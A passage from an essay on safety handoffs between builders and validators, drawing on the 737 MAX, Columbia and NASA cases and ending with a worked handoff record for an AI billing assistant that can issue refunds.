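**A named owner** gives people somewhere to take a problem that belongs to no team. For example, nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function, and someone responsible for all of it might have asked for that. But the shuttle programme was a kind of single owner, with control over cost, schedule, safety and waivers, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this was not an effective check. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was expected to review his own work independently.

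The owner should therefore have to make sure every check happens, but have no power to waive one. The US Navy's submarine safety programme works roughly this way. Its programme managers can't alter a safety requirement without approval from both the organisation that owns that requirement and the one that verifies compliance. An owner responsible for hundreds of models would, like the British bank manager, answer for all of them but be able to examine almost none. Owners also change jobs, which creates another handoff.

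**Testing the deployed system** would have revealed another fault in the 737 MAX. Boeing's approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80% of the planes, according to DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House of Representatives' investigation. A tester could have found this by feeding the two sensors of a finished plane different readings. After Boeing discovered the fault, it kept building planes with it and concealed it from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year. A validator who finds a fault in a live system therefore needs the right to report it outside the team responsible.

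Tests also have to resemble real use. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force a pilot needs to turn the manual trim wheel, which can become very heavy at high speed. Unlike airline pilots, test pilots know which failure is coming. The people who run a test can bias it too. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the plane was awaiting approval to fly again.

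For an AI company, this remedy mostly adds security and privacy risks. Validators would need access to live tools and perhaps to real conversations, and a badly contained test can harm people outside the company, as happened several times in 2026. Anthropic's promise that more staff will use the public version of Claude Code is an easy form of this remedy. Such use should catch faults that appear in everyday work, but it is less likely to catch dangerous behaviour that appears only after an unusual request.

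**Written assumptions** help the receiving team notice when something it relies on has changed. The hospital studies of I-PASS offer mixed support for this remedy, and writing down a model's limits was not enough in the case of the space shuttle Columbia. Engineers estimated the foam damage with a model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. They knew the foam was far outside the model's test data and noted this at the bottom of a slide. Boeing had recently moved the work from California to Houston, after the shuttle programme predicted that losing experienced engineers would raise the risk. The Houston team did not ask the California team for help.

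Exceeding a limit should trigger a new check, and the trigger should leave little to the builder's judgement. Boeing thought the low-speed change to MCAS wasn't critical, so a rule to report significant changes to the regulator would not have helped. Boeing would have had to report it under a rule covering any change to the speeds at which MCAS acts or how far it moves the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommended that manufacturers highlight any functional change, regardless of its initial hazard rating.

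Strict triggers produce more false alarms, and records pile up. The shuttle programme had 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and it had left over 1,160 of them (more than 36%) unreviewed for ten years. If each assumption had an expiry date, somebody would have to renew it or admit that nobody was checking it.

Embedding validators with builders is the most direct attempt to combine independence with knowledge. An embedded validator hears about a change before anyone files a request, and may learn enough about neighbouring systems to suspect a combined effect. Boeing's delegates also worked alongside the builders, but they were Boeing employees, so their case is not a fair test of this remedy. The inspector general concluded that the arrangement did not ensure enough independence.

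In NASA's 2005 design, the warrant holders had separate managers and budgets, but the trusted agents who supplied their information also worked on the projects. Dulac and colleagues pointed out that this exposed the agents to schedule pressure, and that extra work in either role could make them less alert to safety problems. A decision-maker who relies on such agents is less independent than the organisation chart suggests. The researchers analysed the design but did not measure how agents behaved.

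Embedded validators should therefore do no project work, and their pay and promotion should depend on the validation group. Friendship and shared assumptions will still have some effect on their judgement. A company could have the embedded validator collect the facts and a colleague who has never sat with the builders make the final judgement. That would preserve most of the benefit of embedding, but the second validator would need time to catch up. A company with 20 building teams would also need 20 embedded validators, whereas a central group of eight might manage the formal reviews.

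**An audit for unassigned checks** lists the conditions that keep a system safe and identifies who verifies each one. Dulac and colleagues did this on paper for NASA's new authority, tracing every safety requirement to the part of the organisation responsible for it. They found omissions and overlapping duties that might cause conflict. This is the best direct evidence that such an audit can find gaps before an accident, although nobody knows how many of those gaps would have mattered.

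An auditor could also have found two of the gaps behind the Columbia accident by comparing a list of the shuttle's parts with a list of duties. The shuttle's integration office covered every part of the shuttle except the orbiter, which carried the crew. Since 2001, the programme had required its contractor to analyse hazards only within each subsystem, and no longer across the whole vehicle.

Getting managers to act is harder. Outside experts recommended more independence for NASA's safety organisations in 1986, 1990 and 2000, and NASA never gave them enough. After the MAX crashes, the FAA agreed with all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office lists two as still open. One concerns the rule that let Boeing reassess only the changed parts of the plane and the areas they affected, which makes combined effects easy to miss. Even an audit team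 that reports to the board therefore needs a deadline for managers to answer each finding, or they will overrule its warnings.

### A worked handoff record

Suppose an AI company is releasing a new version of an assistant that answers billing questions for an online shop. For the first time, the assistant can issue refunds itself. The record below passes from the builders to the validators and then to the staff who run the assistant.

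| Assumption | Owner | Check before release | Re-check trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can refund at most $40 per order | Head of payments | Validators ask the live system for 200 larger refunds, and it must refuse them all | Any change to the limit or the payment tools |
| A person reviews every refund over $30 within four hours | Head of customer support | Validators plant 20 suspicious refunds without warning and time the response | More than 250 reviews in a day, or any change to the refund limit |
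| The assistant can open only the current customer's account | Head of data engineering | Validators log in as one test customer and try to open another's account | Any new tool or data source |
| The live model, instructions and settings match the tested version | Release engineer | Validators compare digital fingerprints of the live and tested files | Any mismatch, which sets off an automatic alert |
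| Conversations rarely exceed 30 messages, the longest in the test set | Head of evaluation | Validators compare the test set with a week of trial conversations | More than 2% of a week's conversations exceed 30 messages |

The product director is responsible for the whole release and must make sure someone completes every row. Only the head of validation, who reports to the chief risk officer, can waive a check. Each row expires after six months unless its owner confirms it. A flawed assistant can still pass a check. If it wrongly granted 1% of oversized refunds, it would have a 13% chance of refusing all 200 in the test, so the payment system should enforce the $40 limit too.

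Three months later, the product team wants to raise the limit to $200. It considers the change minor because the assistant's refunds have been accurate so far. The trigger includes the limit itself, so the team has to report the change anyway. The validators repeat the first check with the new limit, and the assistant passes.

The second row is the problem. The assistant has been making about 200 refunds a day that need a person's review, and the support staff can handle 300. The higher limit adds another 400 a day, all over $30. The staff now receive 600 a day, so the backlog grows by 300 every day and the four-hour promise fails on the first afternoon. The payment tool, the assistant and the support staff each work as before, but together they can no longer meet the promise. A hurried team would probably leave out the trigger that catches this, because the request to raise the limit is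 about payments, not customer support.

The record can still miss an assumption that nobody thought to write down. Here, everyone assumes that refunds go back to the card used for the purchase. If the shop later lets customers choose a different card, a thief who takes over an account could send refunds to their own card, and none of the five rows would require a new check. An audit team might find the gap by asking the payments staff what stops a refund from reaching the wrong person and who last tested that safeguard.
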